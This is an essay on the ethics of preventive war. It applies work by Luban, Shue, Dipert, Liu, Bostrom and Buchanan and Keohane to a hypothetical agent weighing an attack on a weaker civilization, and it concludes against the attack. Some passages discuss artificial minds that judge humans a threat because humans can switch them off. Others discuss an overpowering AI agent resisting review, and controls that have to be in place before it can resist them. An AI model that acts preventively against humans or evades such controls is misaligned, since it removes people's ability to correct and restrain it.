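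A state also is not allowed to reach the threshold by adding up small risks over time. If the chance of attack is 10% a year, the cumulative chance reaches 80% in a little over 15 years. But Luban thinks an opponent with a 10% chance of attacking in any given year probably has no intention of attacking. He wants evidence about the opponent's history, policies and intentions, and he does not count the possibility that its future leaders will change course. The danger from the Neighbour is far smaller than 10% a year. If its 5% risk were spread evenly over the 200 years and then continued at the same rate, the cumulative risk would take about 6,300 years to reach 80%.

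Some American planners in the early Cold War used the reasoning Luban rejects. *MAD with Aliens* (Korhonen, 2013) recounts that they thought nuclear war was almost certain eventually and would be more destructive the later it came, so the United States should start it. In 1954 a military study group briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke war before the Soviet Union had enough hydrogen bombs to threaten American territory. But a small annual risk need not make war certain if it keeps shrinking. If the risk began at 1% and fell by a fiftieth each year, the chance of war ever happening would be only about 39%.

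The Neighbour has at most one of the four features of a rogue state, a growing capacity to threaten others, and even that capacity may have no military purpose. Luban's doctrine therefore does not permit the agent to attack it.

Shue thinks Luban still underestimates the danger of mutual fear. When the United States government announced in 2002 that it might attack rogue states, Shue knew of no evidence that any government then on its list of such states was committed to attacking America whatever America did. The announcement gave those governments a new reason to strike first. He makes an exception only for "predatory" enemies, who are determined to destroy their target however it behaves. Threatening them creates no new enemies, because they are already doing all the harm they can.

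This exception is narrower than Luban's. A state could have all four of Luban's features and still hold back if it felt safe or feared retaliation. Shue's test is more useful for limiting mutual fear because it requires judging whether the enemy's conduct depends on one's own. It is also harder to apply, since an enemy that has never felt safe gives little evidence of how it would behave if it did.

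Shue warns that prevention can go wrong even against predatory enemies. Killing them may lead others to take their place. In Vietnam, the number of living enemy fighters rose along with the American count of the dead. A complacent enemy that learns of a coming attack may become desperate and use its worst weapons while it can. Listing too many enemies is also dangerous, because everyone wrongly listed gains a reason to attack. After the invasion of Iraq, the American official John Bolton suggested that it was justified partly because Saddam Hussein had scientists capable of building nuclear weapons. Shue guessed that at least half the world's governments employed such scientists. A similar standard for civilizations would make almost any that had discovered physics a target.

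The exception also concerns only the consequences of an attack. Predatory enemies who did not choose their hostility would be innocent, so the agent would still need a lesser-evil justification to attack them.

### A simulation that favors prevention

Dipert argues from simulations that a general permission to act preventively need not lead to more wars. He used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any single round by attacking, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. His baseline players used tit-for-tat, copying the opponent's last move, but they also started wars at random in 1% to 15% of cases and sometimes stopped fighting without waiting for the other side to stop.

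Preventive players behaved the same way, except that they could also strike first. When the opponent was going to attack in the next move or two, the preventive player struck between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the version. The rate of "false" preventive attacks, against opponents who were not going to attack, ranged from 1% to 20%. Dipert ran tournaments among dozens of these strategies, each lasting thousands of rounds, and recorded the total destruction and which strategies did best.

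The preventive players often beat the baseline ones, and with some settings the two sides together suffered less destruction. But when the rate of mistaken attacks rose much above 10%, total destruction increased, even if one player kept an advantage. Dipert concludes that a state may need to be right roughly 90% of the time. He admits that this threshold is very sensitive to the payoffs and other settings, and that such an idealized model cannot prove that any real policy would work.

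The model also leaves out the possibility that worries Schelling and Shue, that a player will attack because it fears a preventive attack. Each version of a player made unprovoked attacks at a fixed rate, even against opponents that believed in prevention. The preventive players could also act on what their opponents were about to do, which no government can observe. Every player survived to the next round, so the game had no equivalent of extinction. The simulation shows that accurate prevention can reduce destruction if it does not frighten anyone into attacking, which is a much weaker result than Dipert needs.

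Dipert's threshold, even if we accept it, rules out attacking the Neighbour, because with a 5% danger at least 95% of attacks on civilizations like it would be mistaken. The imaginary test that flagged 140 civilizations as dangerous would not be good enough either, because 95 of them were harmless. Dipert also proposes that a state considering preventive war should ask how much conflict would result if every other state launched one in the same circumstances. If every civilization attacked at a 5% danger, there would be far too much conflict.

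Dipert and Shue disagree about whether to publish the conditions for an attack. Shue wants them to be precise, so that nobody who falls outside them has reason to be afraid. Dipert worries that an enemy could learn from a precise policy how far it could safely arm and what it should hide. Both dangers seem real, so there may be no safe way to announce a policy of prevention. Dipert grants in a note that it would be best to renounce first strikes altogether if all serious enemies could be deterred, but he favors keeping the option because he thinks some cannot be.

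### Humanity as the potential rival

Suppose an older civilization with ten billion people finds Earth and estimates a 5% chance that humans will one day be able and willing to destroy it. It is in the same position as humanity's agent, so whatever permits an attack on the Neighbour also permits an attack on humans. Partiality toward humans does not change this. Humanity's agent can justify destroying the Neighbour only by valuing one human life more than 20 of the Neighbour's. If it may do that, the older civilization may value one of its own people more than 20 humans.

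People who did not know which civilization they belonged to would have a strong reason to reject a rule that lets every civilization act preventively. If the stronger of two equally large civilizations destroys the weaker, a randomly chosen person has a 50% chance of dying. If it waits, that person's chance of dying is at most 2.5%, because the chance that half the people in the two civilizations will die is at most 5%.

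An observer might also put the danger from humans higher than 5%, because all four of Luban's warning signs have appeared somewhere on Earth. But they appeared in particular governments, not in humanity as a whole, and wars between humans are weak evidence of a plan to attack anyone else. The observer would have much better evidence if humanity's agent had already destroyed the Neighbour.

Peaceful growth could also look threatening. Korhonen calculates that a 1,000-kilogram spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light has as much energy as 0.1 gigatons of TNT, about twice the yield of the largest nuclear weapon ever exploded. At half the speed of light it has 3.3 gigatons, about half the yield of the world's entire nuclear arsenal. A civilization on one planet might be unable to detect such a probe in time, let alone tell whether it was a weapon. He therefore advises caution about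 interstellar missions.

Even a benevolent civilization might want to stop humans early. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Seth Baum, Jacob Haqq-Misra and Shawn Domagal-Goldman, 2011) describes a scenario in which a civilization that values life everywhere sees how humans treat their own planet and attacks before they can spread. Humans would be harder to destroy after they had expanded, so the civilization would have a reason to act quickly. Changes in Earth's atmosphere might already reveal human growth. Luban's restricted doctrine would forbid this attack because the attacker would not be defending itself.

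The artificial minds on Earth could most easily claim permission to act preventively. Humans may be able to switch off the machines these minds run on, so the minds might well estimate the danger from humans at far above 5%. If humans announced that a 5% danger permits them to attack, they would give ten billion minds with no hostile plans a reason to form them.

The agent could reply that what it does to the Neighbour will not change what some older civilization does to humanity. This reply is weak between states, because they share a rule against first attacks and each violation weakens it. Humanity shares no such rule with a civilization it has never met, so the objection that attacking the Neighbour makes an attack on humanity more likely is weaker here. But to be consistent, the agent still cannot call an attack on humanity unjustified if it would make the same attack on the same grounds.

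### The dark forest

Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) imagines a universe in which a rule against first attacks could never take hold. Liu compares it to a forest at night, in which every civilization is an armed hunter who shoots any other hunter he finds. The argument can be set out in five premises:

1. Every civilization's first need is survival.
2. Civilizations keep growing, but the amount of matter in the universe does not.
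3. Distant civilizations cannot verify each other's intentions, or find out what each believes about the other's.
4. A backward civilization may suddenly overtake an advanced one.
5. A first strike can destroy its target completely without revealing who launched it.

The conclusion is that a civilization should stay hidden and destroy any other it detects. The first premise is plausible, but the others are weaker than they appear.

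Scarcity is a poor reason to attack. Korhonen points out that a civilization able to cross interstellar space must already know how to live in closed habitats and recycle almost everything, so it has little need for an inhabited planet. He thinks such civilizations would have ample room for thousands of years at least. Steady growth would eventually use up any supply, but conquest would barely postpone this. A civilization that grows by 1% a year doubles its needs about every 70 years, so if it doubled its resources by conquest, it would gain only another 70 years.

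Undetectable intent is the most credible of the five, and Korhonen accepts that civilizations may be unable to verify that others are peaceful. But not knowing a civilization's intentions is no evidence that it is hostile, and in Schelling's game a side should attack only if the risk is above the limit. An attacker also would not know its target's strength. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century invader who approaches a modern seaside resort, sees the sails of the pleasure boats, and decides his war galleon has nothing to fear. An advanced civilization might also pose as a primitive one to draw out aggressors and destroy them.

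Dam (2026) reports in *First Attack, Final Offensive* that game theorists have drawn opposite conclusions from this uncertainty. Karim Jebari and Niklas Olsson-Yaouzis argued in 2018 that mutual fear may drive civilizations unable to communicate into war, like the two players in a model of the Cold War. In 2024 Jebari and Andrea Asker argued that finding one civilization nearby would suggest that there are many more, and that something keeps them from attacking each other. Two civilizations that both reasoned this way could avoid a war caused by mutual fear.

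A civilization has some reason to act early because its rivals may advance suddenly. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers civilizations that travel close to the speed of light. Less time passes for them than for slower civilizations, so an enemy could seem to them to emerge very quickly. The article treats this as a strong motive either to hide or to send out probes that destroy possible enemies in advance.

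But a leap can also make an attack fail. Korhonen estimates that if the galaxy contained a million evenly spaced civilizations, they would be about 200 light years apart. An attacker would see its target as it was 200 years earlier and would need at least another 200 years to reach it. In those 400 years, the target could develop weapons or settle elsewhere. If the Neighbour were that far away, an attack launched today could not arrive before the end of the 200 years that the agent's estimate covers.

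Liu's argument depends most on the strike being both decisive and untraceable. Korhonen multiplies four probabilities: that the attacker has identified every important target, that it hits them hard enough, that it permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and that no other civilization steps in to punish it. If each is 95%, all four hold with probability 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, which leaves an 18.5% chance that someone strikes back. At 90% each, that chance is 34%. To reduce it to 5%, the attacker would need to be about 98.7% sure of each.

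These figures probably overstate the danger, because survivors might be unable or unwilling to retaliate. Korhonen also overlooks civilizations that are harmless now but may become dangerous later, such as the Neighbour, when he argues that a civilization worth fearing can always strike back. Against such a target, his case depends on delay and on survivors. At 1% growth, 5,000 survivors would become seven billion in about 1,400 years. (Korhonen says 700 years, which would take 2% growth.) An attacker that wanted permanent safety would therefore have to kill everyone or guard the ruins indefinitely.

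A civilization considering a preventive attack would also have to worry about witnesses, because exterminating a harmless neighbour would give everyone else a reason to fear it. Korhonen thinks the most dangerous witnesses might be members of the attacker's own species, such as those in its colonies, because they would be its closest competitors and retaliation for the attack might hit them too.

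Dam models undetected third parties mathematically. Ten of the 16 earlier treatments that Dam examined assume a known set of players. In one of Dam's three-step examples, an agent has found an aggressor that will attack it at every step after the first. If nobody else is involved, the agent can expect to survive to the start of 2.63 steps if it strikes, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing. But an undetected party might punish the strike or reward restraint. Striking is the better choice regardless of the agent's other beliefs only if the agent puts the chance of an undetected party acting at 44.5% or less. With 200 steps after the first, the limit falls to 3.9%.

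This result does not favor peace over attack, because an undetected party might just as well punish restraint or trade. In another example, a strike protects the agent by attracting a weak attacker, which leads a strong one to look for other targets. Dam recommends no course of action. But the result does undermine Liu's argument, which tries to settle the matter using only facts about two civilizations. An agent that plans for centuries would need to be almost certain that nobody else will act, or have some idea of what others would do.

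### What stronger civilizations might expect

Nick Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) considers what such unseen parties might want. It argues that there may well be a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences and agreements prevail on the largest scale. They could be advanced civilizations elsewhere, beings running a simulation that humans live in, or a god. If they have norms, Bostrom thinks humans may have moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that respects them. An AI that cared only about humanity, or insisted on human norms no matter what, might be selfish and arrogant as well as unwise.

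Bostrom writes about the design of AI, but his argument applies directly to the Neighbour. If the host's norms protect the weak, destroying an innocent civilization for humanity's sake is about the worst way to violate them. One reason to expect protective norms is that almost every civilization is weaker than some other, or cannot be sure that it isn't, and so would benefit from a rule against suppressing harmless newcomers. But the strongest civilizations need that rule least and would probably have the most say. They might care only about order, or they might approve of suppressing dangerous species early, in which case they might also want to suppress humanity.

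The agent cannot settle this by guessing, but some wrong guesses are easier to correct than others. If it declines to help the Neighbour and later learns that stronger civilizations expected it to help, it can start helping, but it cannot undo the Neighbour's destruction if it later learns that they forbid such attacks. After an attack, the stronger civilizations would also have seen how humanity treats weaker ones, and could take that into account when deciding how to treat humanity.

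## Buchanan and Keohane's proposal for institutional control

A general permission to act preventively is dangerous largely because each party would judge its own case. Buchanan, a philosopher, and Keohane, a political scientist, accept this but argue in *The Preventive Use of Force* that a state may use preventive force, though only within institutions that test its evidence beforehand and hold it responsible for the results.

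### The four views they reject

Buchanan and Keohane start from the cosmopolitan premise that the basic human rights of all persons count, wherever they live. The people a preventive attack would kill therefore count as well as the people it would protect. They let a government give limited priority to its own nation, but this is hardly enough to justify valuing one human life above 20 of the Neighbour's.

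Buchanan and Keohane think a blanket prohibition on preventive force, which they associate with Walzer, is too strict. They assume that force is sometimes permissible to stop massive human rights violations already under way, and see no reason why it could never be permissible before the violations begin. Like McMahan, they appeal to the law of conspiracy. Waiting brings better information but can also make it harder to act. Britain and France had better reason to fear Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but by then Germany was harder to stop.

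As Buchanan and Keohane understand the legal status quo, a state may use preventive force only if the United Nations Security Council authorizes it. The Council has fifteen members, and any of the five permanent ones (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a decision. Banta's *Grasping neither war nor peace* (2018) explains that Buchanan and Keohane find this arrangement both too strict and too lax, because one permanent member can block a justified attack for bad reasons, while states that propose or approve an unjustified one face no penalty.

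On the national interest view, leaders may use preventive force whenever it serves their country. Some people hold this view on moral grounds, because they think leaders' supreme duty is to their own nation. The view conflicts with the cosmopolitan premise because it gives foreigners' rights no weight of their own. An agent that cared only about humanity would hold the same view, with humanity in place of the nation.

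The last view is an expanded right of self-defence, which the United States government claimed in 2002. It would let a state attack a distant threat on its own judgement. Unlike the national interest view, it requires a threat, but nobody else checks whether the threat is real.

### How the scheme would work

A state that wants to use preventive force must first sign a contract with a diverse group of other states and then present its evidence to the Security Council. By Banta's account, the evidence must show that someone is planning a wrongful act that would cause sudden and massive violations of human rights, and the preventive attack must meet the usual conditions of a just war. According to Buchanan and Keohane's later article, *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, states that doubt the need for force must be able to question those that favor it during such a hearing, and the discussion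 must cover non-military options.

Buchanan and Keohane would also require the state to agree, before attacking, to let an impartial body investigate afterwards. The investigators would check whether the state's claims to the Council were true and reasonable, and whether the force it used was proportionate. An unfavorable report would carry penalties. Under present law, a state that fights in self-defence has to report to the Council, but it writes the report itself and the law attaches no consequences to a bad one.

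A permanent member could defeat this by vetoing the report on its own war. Adapting a suggestion by the lawyer Thomas Franck, Buchanan and Keohane say the Council could prevent that by agreeing in advance to treat the choice of investigators, their report and any recommended penalties as procedural matters. Those need only nine votes and cannot be vetoed.

If the investigators find the attack unjustified, the attacker owes compensation. A strong state might promise to pay and then refuse, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it place assets in escrow before attacking. The United States and Iran used escrow in the agreements that ended their hostage crisis in 1981. An unjustified attacker occupying the target country would still have to feed and protect the population, but would lose much of its power to make decisions there.

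The scheme also provides for penalties against states that wrongly oppose an attack. If the investigators conclude that the danger was real and the attack proportionate, states that took no part may have to pay for rebuilding or help keep the peace. Buchanan and Keohane compare these states to conscientious objectors, who may refuse to carry a weapon but must accept comparable burdens and risks, for instance by serving as medics.

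If the Council blocks the attack, the state may take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which would hold its own hearing and later review. This is the most contentious step, because it bypasses the safeguard of the veto. The political scientist I. L. Claude compared the veto to a fuse in an electrical circuit, since it stops the Council from acting when the great powers are in sharp conflict.

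Powerful states might accept all this because they want allies. Other countries paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had approved. By early 2004 the United States was paying over 80% of the cost of the Iraq war, which the Council had not approved.

Suppose Country A believes Country B is developing a virus as a weapon and could release it in two years. A signs the contract, shows the Council its intercepted messages and puts $40 billion in escrow. Ten members vote for a raid on B's laboratory, but a permanent member vetoes it. A turns to the democratic coalition, which examines the evidence again and approves the raid. After the raid, investigators search the ruins. If they find the weapon, the state that cast the veto may have to help pay for the damage. If they find a vaccine factory, B receives the money in escrow.

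The deposit also discourages false alarms. Suppose A expects to gain $30 billion by crippling B's industry and privately thinks there is only a 20% chance that the weapon exists. If A loses its $40 billion deposit whenever there is no weapon, its expected loss is $32 billion, which is more than it expects to gain from the raid. If A were 90% sure, its expected loss would be only $4 billion.

A decision not to attack is harder to review. If nobody raids the laboratory and B releases the virus, the states that blocked the raid were plainly wrong. If B never releases it, there may have been no weapon, or B may have changed its mind, and investigators may never get inside to find out. Reviewers would therefore identify mistaken attacks more reliably than mistaken vetoes.

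Buchanan and Keohane later lost confidence in the democratic coalition. Elected leaders answer to their own citizens, so they may discount the harm they do to foreigners. China and Russia might also treat the coalition as an alliance against them. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* they prefer a contract in which a democratic government authorizes chosen states in advance to intervene on its territory, for example after a violent coup. The article is about stopping atrocities and protecting democracies, not preventive war, but the contract gives the country where the fighting would happen a say that it lacked in the original scheme.

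### Whether a fair procedure can make an attack just

In *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005), Lee argues that anyone who defends preventive force must explain how the target can be liable to attack when its aggression is only expected. Lee objects that Buchanan and Keohane's procedure leaves out this step, which is the most important one. Even if a hearing establishes that a country will probably attack, it cannot make the country's people liable if they have done nothing to become so.

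Lee also thinks preventive force and humanitarian intervention differ morally. A government carrying out a massacre is already violating rights, so permission to stop it does not obviously extend to attacking a government that has only alarmed its neighbours. Lee also does not regard the body that hears the case in advance as a court. It might become one over time, but that possibility does not legally justify an attack today.

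Lee's paper on intervention after the September 11 attacks raises a more practical objection. Rules often succeed because they draw a bright line, as "no first use" of force does. A rule that allows first use under certain conditions depends on judgements that are controversial and prone to bias. Requiring an international body's permission may reduce the bias, but the rule would still lack a bright line.

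Buchanan and Keohane's reply, *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005), defends both their moral argument and the institutions. In a passage that Banta quotes, they write that the institutions can help keep a preventive war proportionate despite the risks of toppling a government. That answers a worry about consequences, but Lee's worry is about liability. Buchanan addressed liability more directly in 2007, arguing that force against people who are wrongfully imposing a dire risk can count as self-defence even if the harm is not imminent. This would cover the officials in charge of B's virus. Like McMahan's account of liability before an attack, it would not cover people who have not wrongfully imposed a risk.

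Lister (2011), in *Are Institutions and Empiricism Enough?*, finds that Buchanan says surprisingly little about civilians. Buchanan argues at length that many soldiers are legitimate targets in a preventive war. But almost any attack will also kill civilians, and Lister thinks we can be much surer of those deaths than of the need for the war. He compares the argument to the ticking-bomb case for torture, which assumes that the interrogators have the right person. Buchanan assumes that institutions can supply the knowledge an attacker needs, but Lister expects governments that want war to withhold some of their intelligence. Buchanan would also exclude states with a recent record of serious human rights violations. Lister replies that this would exclude nearly every state likely to use the institution, including the United States.

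In *Institutionalizing the just war*, Buchanan (2018) later argued more generally that the valid moral principles about starting wars can depend on the institutions within which leaders decide. A ban on preventive war might then be right where governments are unchecked but wrong in a better-organized world. Vinx, in *Institutionalizing the Just War?*, responds that Buchanan treats the ban purely as a moral principle and forgets that it is also a legal rule. A legal rule can be worth keeping even when someone has a good case for an exception, because others rely on it.

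### What happens after the attack

Banta accepts for the sake of argument that preventive war can be self-defence. He doubts that the institutions would keep it proportionate, because neither side in the debate had paid much attention to what happens after the target's government falls. To test this, he imagines a version of the 2003 Iraq war in which the scheme works as intended. In this version, most agree that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction and ties to terrorists, much of the world accepts the invaders as a legitimate coalition of democracies, and the United States agrees to a later review.

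Banta thinks the occupation would still have gone badly. Research on rebuilding countries after wars suggests that an occupier needs about 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants. Iraq had about 25 million people, so the United States needed some 500,000 soldiers there but never had 200,000. Announcing the larger number beforehand would have made the war look like a conquest. The smaller force could not have prevented the looting and disorder that followed the collapse of the state. The scheme also would not have stopped the occupiers from dissolving the Iraqi army, which put about 400,000 soldiers out of work. Iraqis would have experienced the same invasion regardless of what foreign governments had agreed.

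Banta then asks what would have happened without a preventive war. He supposes the worst case, in which terrorists use Iraqi weapons to kill large numbers of Americans and the United States fights a defensive war in response. He thinks that even then, fewer people would probably have died than in the actual war. An estimated half a million Iraqis died as a result of that war, most of them in its aftermath.

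This comparison is the weakest part of Banta's case. It depends on how many people the terrorists would have killed, and the defensive war could have had a terrible aftermath of its own. He also assumes that the investigators would approve the war soon after the invasion succeeded. Buchanan and Keohane want them to judge proportionality as well as honesty, so investigators who reported five years later could penalize a disastrous occupation. An occupier that expected this would have had a reason to prepare.

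Banta is more convincing about the people under attack. The scheme makes attackers answer to other states, which can check what the attackers tell them. The target's population has no such assurance and has good reason to fight back. Banta allows preventive war against a near-apocalyptic danger, but only as a temporary exception to a ban, not as a practice with its own rules.

### Who may authorize an attack, and by what standards

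Kaufman's *What's Wrong with Preventive War?* (2005) separates the morality of preventive war from the authority to start one. Kaufman thinks that both the just war tradition and ordinary morality permit preventive war when it is necessary and proportionate. He notes that Buchanan and Keohane cite only Walzer for the claim that the tradition forbids it. But when states joined the United Nations, they kept only the right of self-defence, so only the Security Council may now authorize preventive force. The right would return to individual states only if the Council proved wholly ineffective, which Kaufman did not think had happened.

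On this view, one blocked vote does not entitle a state to seek authorization from another body. Vattel, whom Kaufman cites, held that a threatened province must not break away from its country even if the country cannot defend it immediately. Buchanan and Keohane are more willing to turn to a second authority, because they think a body that repeatedly fails to protect people loses its claim to be the only one entitled to act.

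Michael Doyle, a scholar of international relations, also wants governments to go through the United Nations first. Carnegie Council's *Striking First* (2008) describes Doyle's book of the same name, which allows states to act alone in rare circumstances. For those cases he proposes four standards, which Columbia Law School's *Doyle Addresses Issue of preemptive Strikes in New Book* lists as lethality, likelihood, legitimacy and legality. Lethality is the expected harm. Likelihood depends on announced threats, past aggression, and the target's power, ideology and form of government. Legitimacy covers conditions such as necessity and proportionality. Legality covers the target's past violations of law and the attacker's efforts to work within it.

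A reviewer for the Cato Institute complained, somewhat unfairly, that these standards include no test of procedure. Legality includes the steps an attacker takes to work within international law, and Doyle also wants a later review. McMahan agreed with most of Doyle's proposals but thought he largely overlooked how liability morally constrains preventive war.

Doyle calls his standards multiplicative, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Suppose judges score each from 0 to 1. Country B's virus might get 0.5 for lethality and 0.8 for each of the other three, for a total of 0.256. The Neighbour would get 1 for lethality and 0.05 for likelihood. Even with a generous 0.5 for both legitimacy and legality, its total is only 0.0125, about a twentieth of B's. This result depends on capping lethality at 1. If judges counted lives instead, the ten billion humans at risk would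 outweigh every other consideration, and the standards would give the same answers as a crude calculation of expected deaths.

### Applying the scheme to the Neighbour

Buchanan and Keohane designed their scheme for states that already share laws and institutions. Applying it to the Neighbour extends their ideas in a way that neither they nor their critics propose.

The agent's case would fail at the first hearing, because the Neighbour is not planning any wrongful act. A 5% chance that it will become able and willing to destroy humanity is not evidence of a plan. If no institution exists to hold the hearing, the agent still may not attack, because Buchanan and Keohane think preventive force is justified only within suitable institutions.

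Kaufman's account seems to imply the opposite. Humanity and the Neighbour have never handed their right to act preventively to a common authority, so each presumably still has it. But Kaufman requires any preventive war to be necessary and proportionate, and an attack on the Neighbour is not necessary while milder measures remain untried.

If humanity nevertheless set up a body to examine the agent's case, and let it consider dangers that nobody has planned, someone would have to speak for the Neighbour, which does not know about the hearing. Fabre's adaptation of Buchanan and Keohane's scheme, in *Military Intervention in Interstate Armed Conflicts*, may help. She proposes a separate body to assess calls for force, made up of state delegations, United Nations officials, human rights organizations and perhaps major charities, because such groups can speak for some of the most vulnerable people.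 Humanity could likewise appoint advocates whose only duty was to the Neighbour, with full access to the agent's evidence and the power to demand more.

Advocates for the Neighbour would be better than nothing, but they would know only what humans knew, and could not say what the Neighbour would accept or how it would answer a suspicion. The voters would also all be human, so they would not be impartial when their own species might be in danger, and the Neighbour could not appeal to anyone else. Artificial minds on Earth are in a better position because they could speak for themselves and hold seats on the body. Humans could not cite distance or ignorance as a reason for refusing them seats.

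A later review would be nearly useless if the agent had destroyed the Neighbour. Investigators could check whether the agent had reported its evidence honestly, if someone had kept the records, but they would have no laboratory to search and nobody to compensate.

Even if the Neighbour survived, its conduct would be weak evidence about whether 5% was the right estimate. Suppose the agent left 20 similar civilizations alone for 200 years each and none became dangerous. The chance of this result would be 36% if the true risk was 5%, and 82% if it was 1%. These 4,000 combined years of observation would therefore favor the lower figure by only a little more than two to one. Investigators could seldom prove the agent's forecast wrong, though they could still judge its methods.

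Penalties would be even harder to enforce, because an agent far stronger than everyone else could take back whatever it had placed in escrow. Such an agent would also not need allies, which removes the main reason Buchanan gives for powerful states to accept review. Fabre, writing soon after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, doubts that even today's powerful states, which are far from all-powerful, would accept review.

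If the agent is an AI, fines may not matter to it, and taking humanity's resources would punish people who had no part in its decision. Controls that operate before an attack are more promising. For example, humans could build weapons that work only with a key held by a separate body. That body might still approve a wrongful attack, but the agent could not launch one alone and then see whether anyone dared to object. These controls would have to be in place before the agent became strong enough to resist them.

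Reversible restraints fare better than destruction because the Neighbour survives and can give evidence, complain and receive compensation. The table compares measures the agent might propose.

| Measure | What investigators could learn later | What humanity could undo |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the Neighbour | Whether the agent was honest | Nothing |
| Disable its industry | How survivors respond to an attack | Some of the damage, but none of the deaths |
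| Hold it below a permanent ceiling | Whether it makes hostile plans while restrained | The ceiling, but not the lives already spent under it |
| Occupy nearby planets | How it behaves without them | The occupation, if humans are willing to leave |
| Agree on temporary limits with inspections | Whether it keeps its word | Nearly everything, since the limits expire |

If the potential rivals are artificial minds, the agent might also be able to stop the machines they run on, keep complete copies of the minds, and restart them if investigators found that the danger had been exaggerated. That would be far less bad than destroying them. But the minds would lose years in the world against their will, and their return would depend on humans who might have become used to using the electricity the minds need.

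The same difficulty affects every restraint that is reversible in principle but not in practice. Humans who settled the planets near the Neighbour would not want to leave them. A civilization denied a technology also cannot show how it would use it, so investigators could always ask for more time. A fair scheme would therefore make each restraint lapse after a fixed period unless the agent seeking to renew it proved its case again.

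Consent would help more than any review. *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* proposes letting a country authorize intervention on its own territory in advance. The Neighbour could similarly accept limits on certain weapons and allow humans to inspect its factories, and humanity could accept the same limits in return.

Buchanan and Keohane insist that a legitimate government be able to revoke such a contract at will. A Neighbour that had become strong could therefore withdraw, so the contract would not solve the commitment problem that gives humanity a reason to strike early. But if the Neighbour expelled the inspectors, that would warn humanity. The agent could then ask the Neighbour to explain the expulsion, and would no longer be relying on a forecast alone.

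## Declining to help a possible rival develop

Refusing to help a possible rival can have the same result as attacking it. If an agent withholds the cure for a plague, as many of the Neighbour's people may die as if the agent had spread the plague itself. Most objections to suppression still seem not to apply to an agent that only keeps humanity's knowledge to itself, because it attacks and restrains nobody. But the agent can be free to refuse help and not free to attack only if causing harm differs morally from letting it happen.

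### Doing harm and allowing it

According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, harming someone requires a stronger justification than failing to prevent the same harm. Holding a swimmer's head under water, for example, needs far more justification than failing to rescue a drowning swimmer. Under the doctrine, allowing harm can still be appalling, as when parents let their children starve. Whether someone does or allows harm is also separate from whether they intend it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, a driver can kill someone without meaning to, and an heir can let a child drown on purpose.

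Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by a person's role in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. People do harm when they start such a sequence or keep going one that would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm when they fail to stop a sequence or when they remove something that would have stopped it. Foot thought this distinction mattered because rights against interference are usually stronger than rights to help.

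Warren Quinn tried to explain why rights against harm are stronger than rights to aid. He argued that if others may injure or kill a man whenever they would gain more than he would lose, he has no real say over his own body, and it belongs in effect to the community. By the same reasoning, if humanity may disable the Neighbour whenever this lowers the total expected loss, the Neighbour's lives and industry are at humanity's disposal. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn had shown only that some rights must take priority, and that for all he had said, these could be rights over just the upper half of the body.

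Fiona Woollard argues that something belongs to a person only if others are not free to damage it and morality does not require its owner to use it for whoever needs it most. A rule against harming provides the first protection, and a permission to allow harm provides the second. If Woollard is right, humanity's freedom to keep its knowledge and the Neighbour's right not to be attacked have the same source, so the agent can't consistently rely on one and deny the other.

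Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, deny that the distinction matters in itself. James Rachels imagined two men who each stand to gain from a young cousin's death. Smith drowns the boy in his bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thought Jones behaves no better than Smith, and in *Killing and Starving to Death* (1979) he argued that letting people die of hunger is as bad as killing them.

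Quinn replies that the doctrine concerns how much justification an act needs, not how bad an unjustified act is. The police may enter a home for reasons that would not permit an ordinary citizen to do so, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by a citizen. Smith and Jones had no justification, so we learn little from comparing them about an agent that has a serious reason, such as humanity's safety. Frances Kamm offers a better test. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could turn it towards five others. Almost everyone agrees that the bystander must not turn it, but if killing were no worse than letting die, either choice would be permissible.

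Jonathan Bennett argued that the distinction between doing and allowing harm looks trivial once we state it precisely. On his account, people do harm if most of the ways they could have behaved would have avoided it, and allow harm if most would not. It is hard to see why the number of alternatives should matter morally. But the account misclassifies some cases. Suppose that any movement by Henry will set off a bomb that kills Bill. Most of what Henry could do would then lead to Bill's death, so on Bennett's account Henry merely allows the death if he sets off the bomb by waving an arm.

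The consequentialist challenge is therefore weaker than it first appears, though no existing account of the distinction fits every case. The agent can rely on the distinction in clear cases but should be careful where accounts disagree.

### Whether favoring humans permits too much

A different defence of refusing aid appeals to partiality. Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, proposes a prerogative that lets people give their own interests up to M times the weight of anyone else's. If M is 10, a person may keep a benefit unless giving it up would spare others a loss more than ten times as great. Scheffler argues that people naturally care about their own projects far more than an impartial observer would, and that morality should take account of this. Bennett points out in *Two Departures from Consequentialism* (1989) that the prerogative need not be selfish, because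 it can cover anything a person cares about, including someone else's well-being.

In *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, Kagan (1984) objects that this prerogative depends only on the size of the losses, not on who causes them. Most people believe they need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. But any M large enough to let them keep the money would also let them kill a rich uncle to inherit $10,000.

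The objection applies directly to the Neighbour. Suppose sharing a medical technology would save 200 million of its people but also speed up its weapons research, raising the chance of humanity's destruction by 0.1 percentage points. The expected loss is ten million human lives, so the agent may refuse only if it gives human lives at least 20 times as much weight. On the weighted count, any weight above 20 would also justify destroying the Neighbour, so an agent with only a prerogative could hardly be permitted to refuse the technology without also being permitted to kill the Neighbour's people.

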